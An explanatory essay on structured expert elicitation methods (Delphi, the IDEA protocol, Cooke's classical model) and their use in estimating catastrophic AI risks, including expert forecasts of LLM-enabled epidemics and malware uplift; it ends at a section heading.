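# Structured Expert Elicitation for Catastrophic AI Risks That Have No Track Record

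## Why ask experts for probabilities when there are no data?

Structured expert elicitation collects experts' probabilities through a fixed, documented procedure designed to reduce bias and record the experts' reasons. Engineers, climate scientists and public-health researchers use it when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody has been able to measure. Researchers now also apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to harms that AI might make more likely but that have rarely or never happened, such as an engineered epidemic or a cyberattack that cripples a country's infrastructure.

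Experts' probabilities are needed because a company that has trained a new large language model (LLM, the kind of AI system behind chatbots) must decide whether to release it, and with what safeguards, before anyone has had the chance to misuse it. Governments increasingly expect an assessment of the risk at that point. A Californian law, SB 53, requires the developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act commits its signatories to estimating and modelling systemic risks. How they should do so remains largely undefined, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper that grew out of a workshop of 22 specialists.

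### When there is nothing to count

A bank can easily estimate its rate of card fraud without a panel of experts. Suppose it processes ten million card payments in a month and finds that 6,000 were fraudulent. The rate is 0.06%, and chance alone would change the next month's count by only a few per cent. If the estimate is wrong, the bank will find out from the next month's figures.

Suppose a government wants to know the yearly probability that somebody starts an epidemic with the help of an AI system. There is no known case, so history can only set an upper limit on the probability. If the yearly probability of a deliberate epidemic were a constant p, the chance of n years in a row without one would be (1 − p)ⁿ. After 50 such years, one can reasonably set aside any p above about 6%, because it would have made that run less than 5% likely. The record doesn't distinguish among values below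 6%, yet a government would act very differently on 5% a year than on 0.005%. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, likewise observe that the lack of biological weapons attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on their probability. The bound holds only if the coming years resemble the past ones, and a new technology puts that in doubt.

"No data" therefore usually means no direct data. Accidents and failed attacks are evidence of a kind. Anthrax that escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed dozens of people, while the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 and apparently made nobody ill. Both cases bear on how dangerous and how difficult such work is, though neither involved AI. For the AI side of the question, Murray and colleagues list four sources:

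- benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks;
- red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system;
- uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI help;
- reports of real incidents.

All of these sources fall short of what the government wants to know. Benchmarks indicate whether a capability exists, but Jackson and colleagues warn against using them to measure how likely or damaging its use would be. Red-teaming and uplift studies give a fuller picture, but they are expensive and apply to one model, so their results go out of date quickly. Incident reports are scarce and often leave out what the AI contributed. Participants in the 2026 workshop expected this last problem to get worse, because once attackers use AI routinely, even figures for attacks without AI will be hard to find.

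Someone still has to turn this evidence into the number needed for the decision. If a trial found that students with an AI assistant completed a laboratory task more often than students without one, the effect on the probability of an epidemic would still depend on how many people want to cause one, whether the task was the hard part, whether the police would notice, and whether the pathogen would spread. No trial covers all these factors. An official who reads the results and calls the added risk "small" has made a judgement about each factor without stating any of those judgements.

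The main argument for elicitation is that judgement enters the decision anyway, and a procedure brings it into the open. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) admits that its reviewers exercise judgement when they license safety systems, often implicitly. The Resources article *respectability looming for expert judgment* (2016) described expert judgement as something of an embarrassment to scientists, who use it constantly but prefer not to discuss it.

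### What makes it structured

The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) uses "expert elicitation" only for judgement that comes out of a formal process. The organisers give every expert the same evidence. The experts assess it, answer one another's questions about their estimates, and may then revise them. The organisers record each expert's answers and reasons, and independent reviewers follow the work from the start. Panels on AI have mostly used the Delphi method or the related IDEA protocol. In both, experts make estimates, learn what the others think and why, and estimate again.

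Pollsters sample a population to find out what share of it holds a view. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, who has run many elicitations on climate and energy, explains in a talk that an expert elicitation should instead reveal the range of responsible judgement in a field, so the organisers look for people who represent every major school of thought (Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*). A minority position may therefore be overrepresented on the panel, and agreement among eight of ten panellists does not mean that 80% of the profession agrees.

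An ordinary interview lets the expert choose what to talk about and how precisely. Morgan's example shows what structure adds. He asks a colleague for the longest time the drive to the airport could take, and the colleague says 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague says it once took 60 minutes and he missed his flight. After one more question, the colleague raises the maximum to 65 minutes. Morgan then asks for the minimum and several points in between, and leaves the best estimate for last because people who start from a single figure tend to stay too close to it.

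A prediction market also produces a probability. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays out if an event occurs, and the price serves as the forecast. But the price doesn't show why traders hold their views, and the outcome must be verifiable within a period for which traders are willing to tie up their money. Few would buy a contract that pays out after a catastrophe, because they might be unable to collect.

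Expert probabilities help decision-makers partly by making language clearer. Morgan reports an exercise in which members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board put numbers on words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that they would call "likely" varied between members by four orders of magnitude. Numbers with ranges remove that ambiguity and make errors easier to notice. In an example from Murray and colleagues, a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly losses do not change, the modellers have to re-examine their estimates, whereas the same evidence would not contradict a prediction of "significant" harm.

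Written assumptions help in a similar way, because two experts who differ may turn out to have answered different questions.

Elicitation does not produce new observations. The NRC tells its staff to collect data wherever they can, and Morgan adds that elicitation is not a cheap alternative to doing the science. Panels evaluate and combine existing knowledge, so their judgements are only as good as that knowledge. Participants in the 2026 workshop thought that experts struggle to give informed judgements without some earlier data to calibrate on. Elicitation and indirect evidence therefore complement each other, and a panel with no benchmarks, trials or incidents to draw on would have little to work with.

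Specialists also disagree about what an elicitation should produce. The NRC wants a distribution that represents the views of the whole technical community. This usually requires pooling, or combining several people's estimates into one number or curve, such as the mean or median. Morgan generally prefers to show the individual answers side by side, because averaging the answers of experts who hold different theories can give a result that none of them believes.

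### Who answers, and what they are asked

Panels on AI risk include domain experts and superforecasters. A domain expert has professional knowledge of the subject, like a virologist who knows which step in growing a virus beginners fail at. A superforecaster is a generalist with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The name comes from forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues began in 2011. Asked about epidemics, a superforecaster would typically start with how often epidemics and attacks have occurred, then adjust.

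The reason to invite both domain experts and forecasters is that knowing a field and predicting it are separate skills. The University of Cambridge news item *Experts Only* reports William Sutherland and Mark Burgman's claim that studies routinely find highly regarded experts no better than novices at making judgements. In health economics, however, *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends people with substantive knowledge over people with training in probability, though it notes that almost every methodological choice in the field lacks empirical support. In their AI work, Murray and colleagues have domain experts make the estimates and superforecasters question their reasoning.

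In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity specialists about a criminal group attacking a large company. Without an LLM, the group's estimated chance of successfully creating and deploying its malware was 25%. This was the baseline risk, the estimate without the AI capability in question. The specialists put the chance at 30–35% with the LLMs available in early 2025. The uplift, or increase caused by access to AI, was thus five to ten percentage points. Professional forecasters had estimated the baseline in another study, and any error in their judgement would carry over into comparisons with it.

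Expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success, so uplift in the success rate is only part of it. With 40 attempts a year, a 25% chance of success and $2 million of damage per success, the expected loss is $20 million a year. Raising the chance to 35% brings it to $28 million. If easier tools also lead more criminals to try, so that attempts rise to 60, the loss reaches $42 million.

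The specialists gave conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume certain conditions hold. They were asked to assume that the group had already got into the company's systems through fraudulent emails, and that a named test task was the hardest one the LLM could solve. Conditions like these separate disagreement about how capable AI will become from disagreement about what a given capability would do. However, readers can mistake a conditional probability for an overall one. If the emails succeed one time in ten, a 35% chance at the malware stage means a 3.5% chance that both stages succeed.

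### Questions that the future will settle, and questions that it will not

"Will any hospital in Ohio report a ransomware attack before 31 December?" is a resolvable question, because on 1 January somebody can look up the answer and score every forecast. "What is the probability that a ransomware attack on a regional hospital succeeds?" asks for a latent quantity, a rate that no single observation can reveal. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) explains that this is a rate under stated assumptions about the attacker and the defences, and that the outcome of any one attack is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates. For example, an attack has an 80% chance of failing if the success rate is 20%, and still a 40% chance if the rate is 60%.

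In principle, many attacks would reveal the rate, as many payments reveal the rate of card fraud, but attackers and hospitals differ from case to case and the software changes in between. The malware question is even harder to check because it concerns a hypothetical LLM whose abilities stop exactly at a chosen task. The health-care guidance advises organisers to ask about quantities that an expert might observe directly. That is sound advice where it can be followed, but models of AI risk need many quantities that no expert could observe directly, and every total computed from them has the same weakness.

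For resolvable questions there are two standard checks. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten happens. The Brier score measures accuracy over a set of N questions,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability stated for question i and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose ten events are in question and one of them occurs. Ann gave 10% to each, so she is perfectly calibrated and scores (9 × 0.01 + 0.81)/10 = 0.09. Ben gave 80% to the event that occurred and 2% to each of the others, and scores about 0.004. Always answering 50% would have earned 0.25. Ann knew how often such things happen, while Ben also knew which one was coming, and calibration alone would not have told them apart.

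Ranges can be checked in a similar way. If people give intervals they believe have a 98% chance of containing the true value, the truth should fall outside two times in a hundred. Morgan's summary of 21 studies with over 10,000 questions shows a pervasive tendency to make these intervals too narrow.

### The nuclear precedent

Researchers who use expert elicitation for AI risks justify it mainly by the lack of precedent. In the malware pilot, Murray and colleagues argue that some AI risks, such as losing control of an AI system, are unprecedented by definition, and that others differ too much from past experience for historical records to be enough. They conclude that early estimates must rely heavily on experts, and note that the NRC has done the same for nuclear power plants.

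Nuclear risk studies have used expert judgment extensively. For NUREG-1150, a study of severe accidents at five American plants, the US nuclear regulator had several hundred experts estimate hundreds of parameters over several years, according to Lorenz and Fritz. Other panels have estimated how often cooling pipes break and operators make mistakes, and how likely a volcanic eruption is at a proposed waste repository. One project on valve failures involved probabilities below one in 100,000.

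The nuclear precedent shows that a regulator can base decisions on documented judgement about events it has hardly ever seen, but it is weaker evidence that such judgement will be accurate for AI. Jackson and colleagues note that engineers can specify and bound the ways in which a reactor fails, whereas general-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended settings. Nuclear panels could also often reason from related measurements. One panel estimating how fire damages electrical circuits had test results for some configurations and had to extrapolate only for the rest. AI misuse also involves attackers, who choose their targets and adapt to defences. Morgan advises particular doubt about whether predictive expertise exists at all where individual and social behaviour determines the outcome, as it does in much of AI misuse.

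The NRC's guidance also advises against elicitation when there are too few experts to represent the technical community, and few people know both AI and a field such as virology or malware. Murray and colleagues estimate that a single cyber risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from specialists with this combination of skills.

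## How do Delphi, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's method turn opinions into an estimate?

Experts who estimate the same probability often give very different answers. Delphi, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model are different ways of turning those answers into one estimate. In Delphi and IDEA, every expert's final answer usually counts equally. In the classical model, the analyst tests the experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who did well.

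### Delphi

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer devised Delphi in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked for the US Air Force. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked seven experts (four economists, a systems analyst, an electronics engineer and a specialist in physical vulnerability) how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first, anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After several more questionnaires, the range narrowed to 167 to 360. RAND kept the report secret for ten years. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gave a public account of the method and described its aim as the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group.

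The obvious alternative was a committee meeting. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, explained what goes wrong in one. The group follows whoever talks most, although talking has very little to do with knowing. Much of the conversation serves the members' own interests, and people give way to the majority. Delphi replaces the meeting with questionnaires:

1. The organisers send every expert the same questions, and the experts answer without knowing who gave which answer.
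2. The organisers calculate the median and the quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and the highest quarter of the answers) and send them to everyone.
3. Experts whose answers lie outside the middle half either revise them or defend them in writing.
4. The organisers pass the reasons on without names, and the experts estimate again.
5. After the last round, the median of the final answers becomes the group's estimate.

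Versions of Delphi differ in how many rounds they have and what the organisers feed back. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. Other organisers stop when answers change little between rounds. Neither stopping rule shows whether the group has moved closer to the truth.

Taking the median helps even before the experts revise their answers. Dalkey pointed out that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. Suppose five experts put a probability at 4%, 8%, 10%, 20% and 60%. If the true value is 30%, the median of 10% is far off, but three of the five experts are further off. Someone who cannot tell which expert to trust therefore has at least an even chance of doing as well with the median as with an expert picked at random.

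Dalkey's team ran experiments in 1968 to find out what the extra rounds add, mostly with students from the University of California, Los Angeles. The questions came from almanacs, so the team could look up the answers while the students had to make informed guesses. One question was how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. First answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After the students saw the median and quartiles and estimated again, the group's median was closer to the truth on 89 questions, unchanged on 80 and further away on 51, so it improved about 64% of the time when it moved. None of the eleven groups had more losses than gains. However, the improvement was small and much less dramatic than the convergence of the answers.

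Seeing other people's guesses can improve a group's estimate even when nobody brings in new information. Dalkey found that some, but not all, of the improvement arose because students who kept their first answer had on average been more accurate than those who changed it. Suppose five people who know something about a subject answer 10, and five who know little answer 40. The group's mean is 25. If the first five keep their answer and the second five change theirs to 25, the new mean is 17.5, which is closer to the better-informed people's answer.

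The most serious charge against Delphi concerns this same convergence. In *Delphi Assessment*, a critical review that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that organisers should replace it with more rigorous questionnaire techniques. In the book version, *Delphi Critique*, he called the resulting agreement "manipulated group suggestion". On this view, experts revise their answers because they have learned where the middle of the group's answers is, and the organisers then present the narrower range as a finding.

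Dalkey's own data support much of this. He found that the median pulled answers toward it much more strongly than the true answer did. The error was larger relative to the spread in the second round than in the first, so the group had converged more than its gain in accuracy justified. If the first median was already very accurate, another round tended to make it worse, and in one experiment with four rounds the answers were best in the second. But the median improved more often than it got worse, which is hard to explain if the procedure produced only conformity.

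The width of a final Delphi range is therefore poor evidence of how certain anyone should be, and readers also need the first-round answers. In the bomb exercise, the highest answer went from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest, but no observation could show whether the truth lay inside the final range.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It keeps Delphi's private estimates and feedback but does not aim for agreement. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, traces it to the Australian government's requests for help with biosecurity decisions. Its developers later tested the whole protocol in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011.

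In the first step, each expert researches the questions and sends in private estimates. Experts may look up anything and talk to anyone except the other panellists. The analyst cleans the data, since people regularly enter proportions instead of percentages or put the lowest value in the wrong box. The analyst then graphs every expert's answer under a code name.

In the second step, discussion, a facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The experts compare evidence and find out whether they have understood the question in the same way. They do not have to agree. In the third step, each expert makes a second private estimate. In the fourth, the analyst combines these estimates, usually by taking the arithmetic mean of the lowest values, the best guesses and the highest values separately. Other pooling rules can give quite different results.

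The form of the questions matters as much as the order of the steps. For a quantity or a rate, experts give four numbers:

- the lowest plausible value;
- the highest plausible value;
- their best guess;
- how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest value.

Experts give their best guess after the two extremes for the same reason as in Morgan's airport example. The word "plausible" discourages them from giving useless limits such as 0% and 100%. Confidence must be at least 50% because an expert who is 40% sure of a range would be saying that the truth probably lies outside it, which experts seldom believe.

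Suppose the question is how many out of 100 attempts by a certain kind of criminal group to install malware at a large company would succeed. An expert gives 4 as the lowest plausible value, 30 as the highest and 10 as the best guess, and is 60% confident in the range. A colleague gives 5 to 20 and is 90% confident. The colleague's range is narrower, but the two ranges express different degrees of certainty, so nobody can compare them directly. The analyst therefore converts all of them to one level:

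lower = B − (B − L)(S/C)

upper = B + (U − B)(S/C)

Here B is the best guess, L the lowest value, U the highest, C the expert's stated confidence and S the common level, usually 80% or 90%. With S at 90%, the ratio S/C for the first expert is 1.5. The lower end becomes 10 − 6 × 1.5 = 1% and the upper end 10 + 20 × 1.5 = 40%, while the best guess stays at 10%. If the expert had given 2% as the lowest value, the formula would have produced −2%, and the analyst would have replaced it with zero.

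Experts often ask why they should state their confidence if the analyst will change the range anyway. Hemming and colleagues answer by citing an earlier experiment in which people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level and the analyst standardised the ranges afterwards.

The formula stretches both sides of the range in proportion to confidence, which is simple but rather crude. If the expert's uncertainty followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve, widening the range from 60% to 90% confidence would take a factor of about 1.95, and the upper end would be 49% instead of 40%. Hemming and colleagues accept the approximation because the ranges mainly help experts compare their views during the discussion, and each expert can use the second round to correct a range that looks wrong. They also report that fitting a curve makes little visible difference to the graphs. The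 approximation matters much more when an analyst puts the upper end into a model of rare, very large losses, because the difference between 40% and 49% would carry through to the total.

For the probability of a single event, such as a deliberate epidemic before 2030, the organisers ask each expert only for her lowest, highest and best estimates. They don't ask for a confidence level, because that would mean asking how sure she is of a statement about how sure she is. Without one, the analyst can't rescale the experts' ranges to a common confidence level, and two experts may mean different things by "lowest plausible".

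### Does discussion make the estimates better?

The IDEA protocol includes a discussion, which Delphi was largely designed to avoid. Early experiments gave some evidence against it. Dalkey had two groups of five answer twenty questions, half through anonymous questionnaires and half in face-to-face discussion with a set procedure for reaching consensus. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer 13 times and the discussions 7 times, which could easily be chance. In a second experiment, 23 people estimated alone, estimated again after seeing the group's median, and made a third estimate after discussing the questions in groups of two or three. Feedback alone improved the median on 8 questions and worsened it on 4, while the later discussion improved it on 9 and worsened it on 8.

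Campbell's study of economic forecasts, which Dalkey describes, had a more mixed result. When two teams that had finished a Delphi exercise met to agree on a few of the forecasts, most of their answers got worse. Discussion improved most of the answers from two other teams, which had made their forecasts without any structure. Written reasons seemed not to help, since Dalkey's team found no gain in accuracy over a control group when it fed back reasons as well as medians.

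Hemming and colleagues nevertheless say in their guide to the IDEA protocol that a single discussion stage within a Delphi process improves accuracy, citing tests by Hanea and colleagues in the IARPA tournament. Anca Hanea also co-wrote the guide, so the claim comes from the people who developed the protocol, though nobody on the panels controlled the answers to the tournament's questions.

In the guide's worked example, discussion improved a panel's estimate of the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, and the other guess was so high that the mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers, including the one with the extreme guess, and the mean fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14. The improvement was large mostly because a single extreme answer can greatly shift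 a mean, whereas the median would have been at or below 0.5 from the start. But if the panel had only taken the median, it would not have learned why one expert disagreed.

The two bodies of evidence are probably compatible. Dalkey's students had similar knowledge of telephones in Africa, could not look anything up, and answered questions that were hard to misread, so they had little to tell each other. Experts on a complicated scenario may each know something the rest do not, and may have understood the scenario differently. IDEA also keeps the final estimate private, while in several of the early experiments the group had to agree on an answer. None of these studies tested discussion on probabilities of one in a thousand or less, where it may be hard to tell a useful argument from a merely vivid one.

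### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA give equal weight to a confident expert who is usually wrong and a careful one who is usually right. In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues proposed measuring each expert's performance and weighting their estimates accordingly. Cooke called this method the classical model.

Experts in a classical-model study estimate the quantities of interest and also answer seed questions. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, but the experts do not know. For example, a panel on cyberattacks might estimate how many of last year's reported break-ins at hospitals began with a stolen password.

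For every question, the expert gives three quantiles. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the 5% quantile, a 50% chance of falling below the 50% quantile, and a 95% chance of falling below the 95% quantile. These values divide the number line into four bins, so they also show how often she expects the truth to fall into each bin.

Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions. When the analyst compares her answers with the truth, the results are these:

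| Where the truth fell | Stated probability p | Observed share s | s ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 0.2 (2 of 10) | 0.277 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 0.45 | 0.3 (3 of 10) | −0.122 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 0.45 | 0.3 (3 of 10) | −0.122 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0.2 (2 of 10) | 0.277 |

The last column adds up to about 0.31. This sum, I(s,p) = Σ s ln(s/p), measures how far the observed shares are from the stated ones and would be zero if they matched exactly. The calibration score is

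1 − F(2N·I(s,p))

where N is the number of seed questions and F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for judging whether counts depart from what one expected. Here 2N·I is 20 × 0.31 = 6.2, and the score is about 0.10. Roughly speaking, if the expert's probabilities were right, a mismatch at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Four of the ten true values fell outside her 90% ranges, where one would have been normal, but ten questions are too few to rule out bad luck.

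Nobody can score a perfect 1 with ten questions, because the ideal split would put fractions of a question in the bins. The best possible split, 1, 4, 4, 1, scores about 0.83. An expert with a split of 4, 1, 2, 3, who missed seven times out of ten, would score about 0.0001. If the first expert had answered twenty questions and missed in the same proportions, her score would be 0.006 instead of 0.10, because chance would no longer be a good explanation for the misses. An analyst can therefore compare scores only between experts who answered the same number of seed questions.

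An expert could earn a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score. For each question the analyst sets a background range and calculates Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the background range that bin i takes up. Suppose the background is 0 to 100. An expert with quantiles of 5, 50 and 95 has spread her probability evenly over the range, so her information score is zero. Quantiles of 10, 20 and 40 give a score of about 0.88. The analyst averages the expert's scores over the questions.

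An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. Take three experts:

- Carla has the calibration of 0.10 from the table and information of 0.9, so her product is 0.09.
- Dan has wide ranges, with calibration of 0.83 and information of 0.4, and a product of 0.33.
- Eve has very narrow ranges, with calibration of 0.0001 and information of 2, and a product of 0.0002.

Dan gets 79% of the weight, Carla 21% and Eve almost none. The analyst usually also sets a minimum calibration score, chosen so that the combined forecast scores as well as possible, and gives experts below it no weight. With this cut-off, experts cannot expect to increase their weight in the long run by stating anything other than what they believe. The final estimate is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

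Calibration usually dominates the result because calibration scores vary much more than information scores. In the 33 studies examined in Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Colson and Cooke later reported in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in these studies were statistically accurate.

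### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

The 33 studies took place between 2006 and March 2015 for clients such as the British government, the European Commission and the US Department of Homeland Security. Each had a panel of 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 seed questions. When Colson and Cooke scored the combined forecasts on the seed questions, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. But the same seed questions had determined the weights, so this result may overstate how well performance weights would do on new questions.

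A fair test would score the weighted forecasts on the quantities of interest, but those usually remain unknown. Researchers have therefore split the seed questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to test them. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the forecast on the missing question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng extended this method to 28 studies and then to 40, and found that performance-weighted forecasts did worse on questions that had not been used to set the weights.

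Colson and Cooke replied that enough questions must be kept for training to tell good experts from bad ones. They set the weights on 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the rest, and averaged over every possible split. Ten seed questions, for example, can be split into eight for training and two for testing in 45 ways. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of 26 or more wins would be about 0.001.

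Performance weights won because their ranges were much narrower and carried twice the information. Equal weights were better calibrated, and the performance-weighted forecasts reached only about 75% of their calibration score, even with the larger training sets. Colson and Cooke multiply the calibration and information scores, so doubling the information more than makes up for losing a quarter of the calibration. Someone choosing where to spend a research budget might accept that trade-off, but someone who needs to know how bad a rare disaster could get might prefer the wider range, because missing the truth would do more harm than a vague answer.

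Another measure, which does not depend on this multiplication, is how often the true value is closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equal-weighted one. In an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, this happened in 74% of 75 million test predictions. Those predictions come from splitting the same few dozen studies over and over, so they represent far fewer independent tests. Cooke, who invented the method, also has an interest in the outcome. Even so, the evidence from several teams suggests that a record on similar questions helps show whom to trust. The IARPA tournament also supports this. Colson and Cooke note that Tetlock's team found its superforecasters by selecting a small group on performance from more than 3,000 people, which is a drastic form of performance weighting.

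All these tests use answers to some seed questions to predict results on other seed questions. They cannot show that someone who estimates last year's break-ins well will also estimate an event without precedent well.

### Design choices that move the answers

The organisers influence the result before any expert gives an estimate, probably most through their choice of panel. Hemming and colleagues advise against using age, publications or peer recommendation to identify the best judges. They recommend including anyone who can understand the questions, with as much variety in background and specialisation as possible. If the organisers invite only people who already worry about a risk, feedback and discussion won't bring in the missing view, and averaging the estimates will make the panel's shared error look like a finding.

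The guide suggests panels of 10 to 20 participants and reports only minor gains beyond 6 to 12, though in Dalkey's experiments the error was still falling at 29 people. Discussion works better in small groups, and in the malware pilot Murray and colleagues split their experts into two because groups of more than five tend not to use everyone's opinion. Of the 20 people they had invited, 11 accepted and only 7 answered every question, and a panel that shrinks like this may end up representing those with time to spare.

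To keep experts from answering different questions, the guide recommends that each question specify the time, place, units and method of measurement, and ask for counts ("how many out of 100") instead of probabilities where possible. It also recommends having two specialists from outside the panel check a draft. Murray and colleagues had to discard the answers of two experts who had misread the question, as conversations after the workshop confirmed. Each task allowed only five minutes for discussion, and a longer one might have caught the mistake in time.

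An anchor is a number that pulls estimates towards it, even if it is irrelevant. Background data can be an anchor, so Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to withhold it until after the first round and let experts start from their own sources. The median that experts see between rounds is another anchor. Experts in the malware pilot received a 25% baseline at the start, which made their answers comparable but also gave them all the same anchor. An organiser could reduce the problem by asking half the panel to estimate the baseline themselves and checking whether their uplift estimates differ from the other half's.

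Fatigue limits how many questions experts can answer. The guide recommends no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, and two to six weeks for a complete elicitation with one group. The malware pilot took two hours and allowed 15 minutes for each of its five tasks, in which experts read the material, made a first estimate, discussed it and revised it. Organisers who need many more estimates can spread them over several months or give different questions to different groups. If they use different groups, the estimates for a single risk model will come from groups that have never discussed its steps together and may have imagined different attackers.

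## What did biosecurity experts and superforecasters predict about AI and epidemics?

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which it described as the largest study yet of expert views on how LLMs might enable the use of biological weapons. The median expert put the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if LLMs could match a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. FRI also asked how far safeguards would bring the risk back down. Tetlock, whose tournaments produced the first superforecasters, was a co-author.

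### Who answered

Forty-six experts and 22 superforecasters took part. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a short memo on the study, the experts included:

- faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories;
- members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium;
- people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity;
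- researchers at think tanks that work on biosecurity.

Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and 8 in laboratory biology only. More than three-quarters had a doctorate. The institute invited the superforecasters because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. TIME reported that both groups answered between December 2024 and February 2025, so they based their judgments on what LLMs could do that winter.

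The institute approached about 1,500 experts, and only about 3% of them completed the survey, probably in large part because it had warned them that the work would take between 5 and 15 hours. People willing to spend that long forecasting epidemics may take the danger more seriously than colleagues who decline, and those who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity are already interested in the subject, which could have pushed the estimates up. But the institute also recruited from molecular biology laboratories, where many people have no professional reason to worry about AI. Nobody knows how the other 97% would have answered, so the medians may not represent the field as a whole.

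### What counts as a human-caused epidemic

The forecasts are for 2028, and they cover more than terrorism because "human-caused" is a broad term. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) explains that in a later survey with 77 participants, the institute counted accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, as well as deliberate ones. If the 2025 participants understood the term the same way, part of the 0.3% comes from accidental releases, which an AI assistant that helps beginners make viruses would hardly affect.

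The historical record is also ambiguous because the influenza epidemic of 1977 may have started with an accidental release. Forecasters who believe that it did, and that it killed enough people to count, have one case in about half a century and might start from roughly 2% a year, while those who reject the case can start far lower. Even if the 1977 epidemic is excluded, 50 years without a case rule out only probabilities above about 6% a year, so the record is not enough to determine which of the panel's figures is closer to the truth.

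### Thirteen assumptions about AI

After the unconditional forecast, Williams and colleagues asked for conditional forecasts of how likely the epidemic would be in thirteen scenarios, each of which assumed that LLMs had reached some capability. The six scenarios that the institute charted assumed that LLMs had achieved the result in the first three months of 2026, about two years before the forecast period.

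Some scenarios described how an LLM performed on a test. In one, it matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio designed to measure how well someone can troubleshoot a virology experiment. Another used a test with long questions about creating biological threats. Other scenarios described the effect on people, with AI enabling 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus. A developer can run tests like these two before releasing a model. Williams and colleagues were trying to agree in advance on what a result would mean for society, so that a company that got that result would already have an estimate.

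The table below shows the experts' median answers for 2028. Its last column converts each probability into the average time between such epidemics if that probability stayed constant.

| What the experts assumed | Median probability | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% | 330 years |
| An LLM matches the best team on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 67 years |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 80 years |
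| As above, but with safeguards on AI models and on orders for genetic material | 0.4% | 250 years |

The second and third rows seem inconsistent. If half of all non-experts could make a living influenza virus, the main technical barrier would be largely gone. An LLM that answers questions as well as the best team of five virologists might help far fewer people, yet the experts associated it with a slightly higher risk. The difference may be noise in a panel of 46. The experts may also have considered that influenza is only one virus, to which many people have some immunity, while general skill at virology would help with others. Or they may have taken the test result as evidence about the world beyond the skill it measures.

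### How much the panel disagreed

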